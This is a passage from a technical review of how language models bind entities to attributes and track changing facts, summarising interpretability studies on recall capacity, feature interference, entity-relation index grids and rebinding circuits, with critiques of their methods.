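where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* a constant. Doubling a model's size would then multiply its capacity by about 1.8, and a tenfold increase would multiply it by about 6.6. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so capacity might also grow in direct proportion to size.

A coarser measurement of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters recorded the shortest list on which recall had dropped below the halfway mark. Size alone did not increase capacity in every family. For the Pythia models, that list length was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs as size grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For the Qwen2.5 models, it was 3, 10, at least 24, and 16 pairs as size grew from 0.5 to 7 billion.

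The two results conflict less than they seem to. The power law covers models only up to 3 billion parameters. The Pythia figures also rise within that range, from 3 to 6 by 2.8 billion parameters, although the law predicts nearly a fivefold increase. The flat part lies mostly above that range, where only the coarser measurement exists. Differences in training may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the coarser measurement, the median was 3 pairs for models from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. In the finer one, model age made no detectable difference once size was taken into account, but only three of the eleven models in that comparison were new.

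Ravulapalli and Chadha list several reasons for caution. They found the power law after looking at the data, and it is based on eleven models from four families. GPT-2 has a measurable capacity in one of the two measurements but fails with even a single pair in the other. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the effect of the number of pairs isn't fully separated from the effect of text length. A fall in recall also doesn't show whether the model has lost the binding or still holds it but can't retrieve it.

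Unrelated text between the list and the question lowered recall considerably. With eight pairs, recall in eight models ranged from 0.27 to 0.96 when the question came immediately, and from 0.10 to 0.31 after 256 tokens of filler. Even with only one pair to remember, the same amount of filler lowered accuracy by a median of 0.137. Some of the apparent reduction in capacity is therefore a general loss of recall unrelated to competition between pairs.

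A halfway point is also a lenient standard for practical work. Ravulapalli and Chadha derive limits on the chance of recalling several bindings together. If a task needs ten bindings and a model recalls each one 95 per cent of the time, it could get all ten right anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on how often its errors coincide.

No capacity curve of this kind seems to exist for the leading commercial models. The nearest public figures come from the eight-needle test, which measures how well a model tracks the order of similar items. A long conversation contains eight almost identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to, say, the third. In March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5 per cent at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent on inputs of between 512,000 and a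 million tokens. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent in that same range and 100 per cent on inputs half as long, according to Simon Willison's weblog. The best models can therefore find one of eight similar items in a very long text almost reliably, but how they would do with eighty is unknown.

### Why shared features invite swaps

Models that take both images and text show more clearly how items interfere with one another. Shown a red square and a green circle, such a model may report a red circle, much as people do after a brief glimpse. A model can also report an object that isn't in the image, even when it binds every attribute correctly. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) separates this error from errors of attribute, position and role.

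The usual explanation for these swaps is that the model reuses the same features across objects. A model that represents red the same way wherever it occurs can describe combinations that were not in its training data, and it needs only 12 directions for six colours and six shapes instead of 36 for all their combinations. But objects that share a feature then have overlapping vectors. Suppose a search for a green T gives a score of 8 to a green T, 4 to anything that shares only its colour or its shape, and 0 to everything else. If there is one green T alongside 49 objects that each share one feature with it, a softmax gives the T only 53 per cent of the attention. If every combination had its own direction, those 49 objects would score 0 and the T would receive 98 per cent.

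In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents combinations of features using shared features or a separate code for each combination. They showed the model single coloured letters and measured how similar its vectors were for each pair of combinations. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared features and at 0.63 with the one expected from separate codes. When the model searched for a target among many objects, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, as a code built from shared features would suggest.

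In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) linked the overlap to errors. For each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, they averaged a model's vectors over images that showed only that object. They then gave three models images with 2 to 40 objects and asked whether a particular object was present. Accuracy fell as the target's vector came closer to the most similar distractor's. The correlations were −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present, where an error meant missing it, and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent, where an error meant reporting it anyway.

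Those correlations are over groups of trials with similar overlap, which removes most of the scatter. The overlap also depends mainly on whether two objects share a feature, so the result adds little to the finding that shared features make the search harder. A second task in the same study by Savietto and colleagues is more informative. The models had to choose which of several coloured squares best matched a given colour. Similarity between the models' own colour vectors predicted their confidence better (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) than distance on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66).

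### Errors that begin with a lost location

Overlap alone doesn't show which step of retrieval fails. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced the steps in Qwen2-VL-7B, using images with a caption that described every object but one. At the last token of the caption, the model clearly represented the undescribed object's location in layers 19 and 20, and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. As with Gandikota and colleagues' strips of panels, one set of attention heads computes the location and a second set uses it to retrieve the features.

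To test this, they swapped the locations of two objects by editing their keys, the way Feng and Steinhardt swapped labels. If the heads find objects by location, the model should then report the wrong object's colour. With four objects, it did so in 93 to 99 per cent of cases when the edit covered layers 21 to 28, where the second set of heads is concentrated.

They then compared images whose objects shared many features with images whose objects shared few or none. The representation of location was weaker when objects shared features. To repair this, they replaced the last token's vector in layer 18 with an average from the easier images for the same location.

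| Grid of objects | Few or no shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Some improvement was expected because the repair supplies the correct location, but the result does show that a poor location signal causes part of the errors. The other half of the loss must have another cause, perhaps the step that fetches the features or imperfections in the averaged vector. Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the location signal, but the arithmetic above suggests one possibility. The model has to find the objects in the caption by their features before it can tell which location is left over, and similar objects compete during that search.

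Taking objects one at a time should help if the trouble comes from handling many at once. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down each object's coordinates before answering, and another to answer directly. Both versions learned to find a single target almost perfectly, but only the one that wrote coordinates still succeeded when the image held several copies of the target, even though extra copies should make the task easier. Its attention also shifted from the distractors to the target.

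The researchers conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. Their search results fit that conclusion, but their counting results are weaker evidence. The direct-answer model trained on images with at most ten objects, and its accuracy fell to zero on images with 11 to 15. It had never practiced giving those numbers as answers, so it could have failed without confusing any objects. On photographs, both the direct-answer and pointing models struggled even with counts in the range they had trained on.

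### Whether text has the same problem

The names in a list rarely share anything, unlike the objects in a crowded image. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, used a task closer to the visual case, the N-back task. The model sees a stream of letters and must report whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. Every letter recurs many times, so only its place distinguishes one occurrence from another. Some non-matching letters are lures, which match a letter one place away from the correct position. With *N* set to 2, fifteen models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79 per cent of lures, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matches.

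Models could make such errors because they attend to the wrong letter, or because they attend to the right one but the others still affect the decision. When models missed a true match, their most important heads had attended elsewhere in only 7 to 16 per cent of cases. When they accepted a lure, those heads had usually attended to it, but Gong argues that this is normal for heads that search for a matching letter. The model also represents how far back the letter was, but its decision makes little use of this.

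Gong then tried a remedy based on each explanation and measured the change in *d′*, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised *d′* by a median of 0.05. Removing half of the letter information from every earlier item except the right one raised it by 0.60, with an improvement in 42 of 43 cases. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the letter information in this way raised *d′* at three places back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the unedited model's 2.42 at two places back.

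The size of that gain is hard to interpret, because the edit depends on knowing the right item, and dimming all the others also identifies it to the model. The gain also doesn't rule out imprecise attention as the cause of leaks from neighbours, since the edit would reduce those leaks either way. But if imprecise attention were the cause, sharpening it should have helped, and it hardly did. When Gong changed the sharpness of every head at once, most models did best with attention slightly flatter than normal. Interference between contents is therefore the better explanation for this task.

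Larger models also have this problem. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Wang and Sun gave models texts that repeatedly assign new values to the same keys. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference, in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and showed no sign of levelling off.

For lists of distinct names, however, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that overlap between the entities' vectors barely improved predictions of which questions a model would get wrong. In seven models, an entity's place in the list predicted errors with a score of 0.59 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding overlap improved the score by less than 0.005. The models also did not tend to answer with the task of the most similar entity. This may be partly because the vectors overlapped little to begin with. Once the researchers removed the component for position,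 the vectors of different entities were almost perpendicular.

So in text, interference can affect the contents of items or their positions. The N-back models confuse contents because the same letters recur, though the items they must recall are only two to four places back, where positions are still easy to distinguish. In a list of twenty distinct groups, the positions become hard to tell apart. A list in which many people love the same few foods would combine both difficulties. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only lists without repeats, so we don't yet know whether the lexical and reflexive mechanisms could still compensate for a blurred position in such a list.

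## Several entities and several relations at once

Suppose a text says, "The table was made in Australia and designed in France. The brush was made in China and designed in Spain." If each entity had just one label, "Australia" and "France" would both carry the table's label, and a question about the table's design would match both. Giving each fact its own label wouldn't help, because "table" would then match two labels, with nothing to show which one was about design. To answer the question, a model has to represent the relation as well as the entity.

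### A grid of entities and relations

Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that the vector at each attribute contains two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. "Australia" would have the indices (1, 1), "France" (1, 2), "China" (2, 1) and "Spain" (2, 2). The indices work like the row and column of a table, and the researchers call each combination a cell.

They tested this on short stories about three entities with four attributes each. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the stories from templates, 1,000 for each of five topics. The researchers collected the vectors at the attributes in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and used partial least squares regression to predict the two indices. Let *H* be the matrix of attribute vectors and *Y* the matrix of their indices, both centred on zero. The first direction *w* is the solution of

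$$\max_{\|w\|=\|c\|=1}\ \operatorname{cov}(Hw,\;Yc)$$

where *c* weights the two indices. The method then removes what this direction explains and searches for the next one. Principal component analysis, which the same team used to find the ordering ID, takes no account of the indices.

Two to five directions gave a nearly perfect fit. The fit was best from about layer 10 to layer 20 of Llama's 32 layers, with a peak at or near layer 15. Plotted along the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with attributes of the same entity lined up along one direction and attributes in the same relation along the other.

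The team tested whether the models use these directions by asking analogy questions, such as "given like table to Australia, brush to?" The answer is China, because the brush was made in China and the table in Australia. They avoided direct questions because a model might answer those by matching words in the text. Their causal evidence therefore comes only from analogies and may not apply to direct questions.

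They first mapped the subspace. They picked 10,000 points across the plane of the first two directions and moved an attribute's vector *h* towards each point *p*:

$$h^{*}=h+\alpha W^{\top}(p-Wh)$$

Here *W* projects the vector into the plane and *α* sets the size of the step. After each edit, they recorded how highly the model still scored that attribute as the answer to the attribute's own question. Each attribute scored highest in its own region of the plane, and its score fell smoothly as the target moved away, so the map divided into cells. A few cells were missing, probably because two dimensions are too few to separate them all.

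The map is weaker evidence than it looks. An attribute's vector starts out in its own cell, so a target in that cell hardly changes it. Cells would appear in any subspace where larger edits do more harm. A control experiment at least shows that this subspace matters more than others. The researchers compared an edit along the subspace with an edit along random directions:

$$h^{*}=h+\alpha W^{\top}(Wh)\qquad\text{and}\qquad h^{*}=h+\alpha W_{\text{rand}}^{\top}(Wh)$$

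As *α* grew, accuracy fell steeply with the first edit and hardly changed with the second.

Steering one index at a time is a better test because each change should produce a particular new answer. Within the subspace, the researchers averaged the difference between vectors with index *j* and vectors with index *j* + 1, then added it to a vector with index *j*. One step in the relation index, applied to "Australia" in the question, should change the relation from "made in" to "designed in" and the answer from China to Spain. A step in the entity index, applied to "brush", should select the next product instead. They also changed each index at the question's last token. In every version, across all five topics and both models, the original answer's score fell and the expected answer's score rose.

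They chose *α* by searching between 0.4 and 1.6, which favours a positive result, and they reported changes in scores rather than how often the answer switched. But an edit that only damaged the model would not be expected to favour Spain. Patching a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, at the last token also affected the answer. Replacing the outputs of those heads with averages cut accuracy much more than doing the same to random heads.

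### Whether the indices carry order or meaning

The entity index must reflect order, because the researchers drew the entities at random. An entity also keeps its index when the story returns to it. In one set of stories, a window, a glass and a keyboard each get one country, and then the story says that the window was designed in Germany. Germany is the fourth country mentioned, but it belongs to the window, which is entity 1. Regressions trained on ordinary stories still predicted the indices well in stories like this.

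That result suggests that an attribute inherits its entity's label rather than getting one from a separate count of attributes. Simple lists do not distinguish between these possibilities. However, the result comes from decoding, not an intervention.

The relation index is harder to interpret because the relations always appear in the same order in the stories the team describes. "Designed in" always comes second, so index 2 could stand for either "the second relation" or designing.

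To separate order from meaning, Dai and colleagues wrote stories in which some relations had similar meanings. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. If the relation index recorded only order, the four jobs should be equally distinct. But the first two had similar positions in the subspace, as did the last two. The grouping changed as expected when the similar relations were the first three or the last three. It was much less clear in a random projection. The relation index therefore encodes some of the relations' meaning.

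The team's other tests don't settle how much the index reflects order. The team shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities. Regressions trained on the shuffled stories still predicted the indices in the original stories, and vice versa, with an *R*² of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect), so the index isn't a count of the words just before the attribute. But the first entity still introduced the relations in the usual order, so the result fits both explanations.

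They also replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly spaced numbers such as 1, 5, 30, 100. The regression predicted these almost as well, which they take as a sign that the model preserves order without exact spacing. This inference is shaky because, if the average vectors for four relations don't lie in a single plane, a linear map can assign them any four numbers, even out of order. The test needed a scrambled sequence such as 1, 30, 5, 100 for comparison.

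Transfer between topics is a more revealing test, because a regression trained on people and cities should work on products and countries if the index means only "second relation". Transfer was uneven, though it improved greatly when the researchers added a translation vector, the average difference between the two topics. However, they computed a separate vector for each cell, so the vector itself could supply the index, as they partly acknowledge. The uneven transfer without the vector suggests that the directions depend on what the relations mean, or on the topic. Stories that introduced the relations in varying orders would better separate order from meaning.

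The grid is also harder to find in natural text. On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents annotated with relations, the regression recovered the indices best in documents that resembled its training examples.

### Evidence from tables, and a third index

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) offers some independent support for separate row and column codes. It reports that some groups of features respond to particular rows of an actual table and others to particular columns.

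A model can also get one coordinate right and the other wrong. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, asked three small models to look up values in tables of 256 cells. When a table with 4 rows and 64 columns was written out row by row, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose a value from the right row 69 per cent of the time but from the right column only 4 per cent. When a table with 64 rows and 4 columns was written out column by column, it got the column right 77 per cent of the time and the row 7 per cent. Random choice would be right 25 per cent of the time for the coordinate with 4 options and 1.6 per cent for the one with 64. The researchers did not look inside the models, so the errors may come from which values are neighbours in the text and not from an internal grid.

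In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) studied how three small models keep relations apart. The texts described two entities, each with a colour and a shape. Shu measured how much of the vector at the question depended on particular combinations of attributes. Combinations of the two colours, or of the two shapes, accounted for 41 to 59 per cent of the variation measured, whether the question was about colour or shape. Combinations of a colour with a shape accounted for about 1 per cent or less. The models therefore kept both relations available, with little mixing between them.

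An index for the entity and another for the relation cannot distinguish the two colours in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", because both colours belong to the same entity and the same relation. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found a further index in three small models for the setting in which a value holds, such as reality, a painting or a belief. A sum of one vector for the entity and one for the setting explained 92 to 95 per cent of the variation between combinations of entity and setting.

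They then trained a small subspace to switch the model's answer between reality and one kind of setting, and applied it to other kinds. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the kind it was trained on, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Without this training, steering with a simple average difference did no better than steering with random vectors.

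### Two characters on one token

In all these cases, each value has its own token. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tests whether one token can carry information about two entities. The researchers prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters in four sentences each. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as brave or patient. They took the vector at each full stop from layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers.

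An ordinary linear probe learns one direction per trait. It would do badly if the model used one direction for "this character is brave" and another for "the previous character was brave". Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe. It has *K* classifiers, called slots, which all characters share, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets. For the vector $h_t$ at full stop *t* and the character *e*, the probe computes

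$$\alpha_{e,t}=\operatorname{softmax}(R_e^{\top}h_t),\qquad z_{k,t}=W_k^{\top}h_t,\qquad p_{e,t}=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{e,t,k}\,z_{k,t}\Big)$$

The router $R_e$ produces the weights *α*, slot *k* gives each trait a score $z_k$, and $p_{e,t}$ is the predicted probability of each trait for that character. Training adjusts the routers and slots together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{e}\sum_{t\ge t_e}\operatorname{CrossEntropy}(p_{e,t},\,y_e)$$

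where $y_e$ is the character's true trait and $t_e$ is the first full stop in the character's description. At a full stop in the second description, for instance, the probe has to name the traits of both the first and the second character. Nothing in the training specifies what each slot is for.

With four slots, the probe learned to use one for the character being described and another for the character just before. The researchers call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. It did much worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list.

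The table gives the probe's accuracy over all characters and positions.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Simple arithmetic explains the first two columns. A probe that perfectly decoded the current character's trait but was at chance on the rest would score about 27 per cent. If it also perfectly decoded the previous character's trait, it would score about 46 per cent. The second slot therefore adds roughly as much as perfectly decoding one more character's trait.

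In Qwen3-32B, the weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the two slots read nearly orthogonal directions. The pattern of similarities among traits also differed between the slots (correlation 0.34), so the prior-entity slot is not just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The slots depended on the order of the descriptions, and neither speaker had their own slot. One of the additional slots held characters that the current speaker had described earlier.

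### What the model does with the second copy

Bogdan and Lindsey then ran four tests on lists of six characters, which included lines such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." Each test had 200 trials.

One question was "Who came after Alice?" The researchers made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from this list into the original run. Those two sentences have the same words in both lists but follow different sentences. The model's answer shifted from "Bob" towards "David". Copying the keys had a larger effect than copying the values, which suggests that attention finds Bob using information stored at his sentence that Alice came before him.

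The second test asked whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. Patching would not work here, because activations from a list with a conflict might already contain the verdict. The researchers used steering instead. They averaged the vectors at trait words that followed a character with trait *x*, and called the result $v^{\text{prior}}(x)$. If Alice has trait $x_1$ and Bob has trait $x_2$, whose opposite is $\bar{x}_2$, the steering vector at Bob's trait is

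$$\Delta^{\text{prior}}=\lambda\big(v^{\text{prior}}(\bar{x}_2)-v^{\text{prior}}(x_1)\big)$$

with *λ* set to 0.1. In the example, it removes "the previous character is tall" from the vector at "cool" and adds "the previous character is uncool". When the researchers added it to the inputs of the MLPs, the model leaned towards reporting a conflict, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Adding it to the keys and values did not produce a conflict. The MLPs at Bob's trait therefore seem to compare it with the trait before it.

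The result was different in the third test, where the model was asked directly whether the list included anyone tall. Alice was funny in the original list and tall in the other. Copying the activations for Alice's sentence from the other list made the model lean towards "yes". Copying those for Bob's sentence, which record that the previous character was tall, had almost no effect. The original list had no other tall character to draw attention away from this record, so the model did not use it.

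The fourth test asked for a name, using a prompt that ended "The tall character is named". The other list swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Copying its activations for Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the answer, but copying its activations for the sentences after them did not. This evidence is slightly weaker because Alice's own sentence still described her as tall. It shows which source the model uses when both are present, but not whether the model could use the second copy if the first were missing.

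A study of copying fits this pattern. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" The words after a name mostly did not store it in a form the model could copy, though a description that closely fitted the person, such as "a physicist" for Einstein, did. But when He and colleagues stopped the later words from attending to the name, the model often gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" instead of "Orwell".

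The first two tests show that the model uses information about the previous character, but they link that information to the slot itself only indirectly. The multi-slot probe read traits from full stops in long descriptions, whereas "Who came after Alice?" depends on a name in a short list. The patches also replaced all the activations for a sentence, not just the directions that the probe had found.

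### Two bindings on one word

Bogdan and Lindsey next looked for an example that would require two bindings on one token, and chose "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vectors at "Alice prepares" can't contain information about the food. The obvious place to bind the food to both people is the word "food".

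Adding an index for each person and each verb would fail here. The two objects would receive

$$\begin{aligned}\text{food:}&\quad(\text{Alice}+\text{prepares})+(\text{Bob}+\text{consumes})\\ \text{drinks:}&\quad(\text{Bob}+\text{prepares})+(\text{Alice}+\text{consumes})\end{aligned}$$

and these sums are equal. A row index and a column index identify a cell only if the vector holds one cell at a time. With two, the superposition catastrophe returns inside a single token.

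The researchers built 100 pairs of sentences like this and tested each with four openings for the assistant's answer, such as "Bob is the one who prepares". The next word had to be one of the two objects, so guessing would give 50 per cent. A score of 75 per cent is possible with only one binding per object. Suppose a model records that Bob consumes the food and Alice consumes the drinks, and loses both facts about preparing. It answers the two questions about consuming correctly and guesses on the other two:

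$$\frac{1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12}{4}=0.75$$

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct.

The models did better when the same content was worded differently. Most were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the object comes first and each person's name can hold a separate binding.

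It is not known how the successful models do this, but Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. A model could form one vector for the combination "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", much as a tensor product does. It could put each person and verb in a separate slot on the same token. Or it could avoid the problem by storing one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop after it.

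A model could also answer without double binding by marking "Alice prepares" and "food" as parts of the first sentence, finding the sentence in which Alice prepares something, and retrieving its object. Even a perfect score would not rule out a shortcut, because each person in the example prepares one thing and consumes the other. A model that knew only who consumed what could work out who prepared what by elimination.

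The test also requires the model to answer in the next word. A model that can write out its reasoning may first restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", which gives each binding its own token.

The researchers had hoped to use these sentences to study how a model stores two bindings in one vector, but the open models they could have examined failed the task. The two models that did best are closed to outside researchers. Both date from November 2025, and no one appears to have published results on this test for later models.

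## Coherence when facts change or must be chained

If a text says that an apple is in box A and later that it has moved to box B, a transformer must use the new binding rather than the old one. It can't erase the old binding, because a later sentence can't change the vectors of an earlier sentence. The model has to record the change at a later token and take it into account when answering.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

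In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied a minimal case in four Gemma and Llama models. In the prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the items in boxes S and R, and the model is asked what Box R contains.

Two hypotheses could explain how a model tracks which object is in which box after a swap. In a global state update, the model works out the new contents of every box as soon as it has read the swap. In retrieval-conditioned rebinding, it leaves the original bindings alone and applies the swap only when a question requires it. Suppose three box-object pairs have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, and the contents of the first two boxes are swapped. Under retrieval-conditioned rebinding, when a question asks about Box R, which has ID 0, the model uses ID 1 instead and fetches the object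 with that ID, the sock, from the sentence that first mentioned it. For the box with ID 2, it keeps the original ID.

The patching results supported the second hypothesis. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer, while information about the boxes affected the answer mainly from the swap instruction onwards. Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the instruction. If the model had worked out all the new contents by then, this should have changed its answers about all three boxes, but it affected only the answer about the box in the original question.

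They then worked backwards from the answer to find the attention heads responsible. They found heads that retrieve the object, heads that direct those retrieval heads to the right place (which they call dereferencers), and further groups that supply the box's new position. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the whole model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. Circuits of 40 to 83 heads scored 91 per cent in Gemma 3 12B (100 for the whole model), 84 in Llama 3.1 8B (99) and 71 in Llama 3.2 3B (71).

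To test whether the dereferencers select an address, the researchers copied only their attention patterns from a text in which boxes R and S had swapped places in the list. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the score of "rabbit", the object at the newly selected place, by 6.79. In a control with new objects in the same order, the new object's score rose by only 0.26. Attention patterns contain no words, so the control was almost certain to show little effect, and the evidence for address selection is the rise for "rabbit".

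The last experiment edited the dereferencers' queries and keys. If these heads compare binding IDs, changing the ID in the query or swapping the IDs in the keys should redirect attention to another pair, and making both changes should cancel the effect. The table shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the new pair and attention to the original one. A value of 2.66 means the ratio grew about fourteenfold.

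| Model | Queries edited | Keys edited | Both edited | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma models match queries with keys, whereas Llama models carry the binding mainly in the keys. The contrast depends heavily on one Gemma model. In Gemma 3 12B, the query edit made a different pair the main target of attention in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for a random edit. The Llama queries must still play some part, because an edited key can redirect attention only if the query responds to the edited direction. They probably select the pair in a form that the difference between average queries doesn't capture.

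### Putting in, taking out and moving

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using longer texts. Each text describes seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on the vector at the last word. Local probes had to predict whether a given object was in the box named in the prompt, and global probes had to predict which box each object was in.

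For objects mentioned in the text, the local probes reached an accuracy of almost 0.9 in CodeLlama-13B (chance is 0.5), while the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12). The local probes therefore covered about four fifths of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy, and the global probes at most a fifth. A linear probe could miss a state that the model stores in another form or spreads over several tokens, but probes at the other words of the prompt and at the preceding full stop did no better.

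The model seems to gather all the relevant changes to a box in parallel once it reaches the question. If it instead worked through them one by one in successive layers at the last word, the box's contents before the last change should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

The model processes a statement that an object is put into a box much as it processes the original description. It uses partly different heads for the two, but they pass on position through the same subspaces. When an object is removed, the model instead adds a tag to the word for that object, and the tag later lowers the object's score relative to the others. But the tag that affects the answer isn't tied to any box, so an object removed from one box becomes a less likely answer for every box. The usual test can't reveal this flaw because each object in it is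 in only one box at a time.

The researchers therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three new cases. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove it from Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
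| The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0, then asks about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

The first case is ambiguous, since a reader might assume the writer named the wrong box and meant the hat to go. The second is clearly a binding error. Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the missing object in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. It did so in only 24 per cent of failures in the third case, probably because the model also has to represent that the peach went in after it came out. Llama 3.1 70B almost never failed in the third case, so larger models can get the order of changes right while still removing objects too broadly.

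### How well models follow a story

In earlier tests with boxes, only large models trained on a lot of computer code could keep track of changing facts, and models trained purely on text failed even with 175 billion parameters. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) instead tested 48 people and a range of models on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place.

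People's accuracy fell from 87 per cent with one stationary object to 65 per cent with three moving ones when they wrote the answer, and from 89 to 76 per cent when they chose it. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100 per cent throughout. The Pythia models were tested on whether they gave the correct ending a higher probability than a wrong one. Their accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion, and it reached the human level at 410 million. The models also handled invented words and improbable objects, so they weren't relying on where things usually belong.

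The comparison favours the models somewhat. People had 40 seconds to read the story and 15 seconds to answer, while a model can attend to every word of the text as it answers. The questions are also easier than those about boxes. A model may be able to find where a key ended up by retrieving only its last move, but to list what a box contains, it has to find everything that went in and discount everything that came out. High scores on the stories are therefore compatible with the failures Tang and colleagues found.

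Transformers can learn a more systematic way to track changes if their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to read a series of reshufflings of a few objects and give the resulting order after each one. The obvious method, applying one reshuffling after another, would take a layer for each. The models instead combined neighbouring reshufflings into larger ones:

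$$h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1}$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the combined reshuffling the model holds at step *t* after layer *l*. Each layer doubles the number of steps it covers, so eight reshufflings need three layers. This works because how the reshufflings are grouped doesn't affect the result, as long as their order stays the same. Some models added a heuristic that first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. They then used the combining method to choose among the rest. Which of the two methods a model learned varied between training runs.

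Li and colleagues' models, like those of Tang and colleagues, showed no sign of step-by-step simulation. But Li's models did compute the complete state at every step, because the task required it. Tang and colleagues suggest that when ordinary text names each object in each instruction, the model doesn't need to do this, since it can look the objects up later.

### Following a chain of variables

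To find the value of c in the program a=5, b=a, c=b, a model has to go from c to b, from b to a and from a to 5. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs of this kind. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that names the variable to look up. The chain that leads to the answer has one to four steps. The other chains are distractors, and some of them branch off from the correct one.

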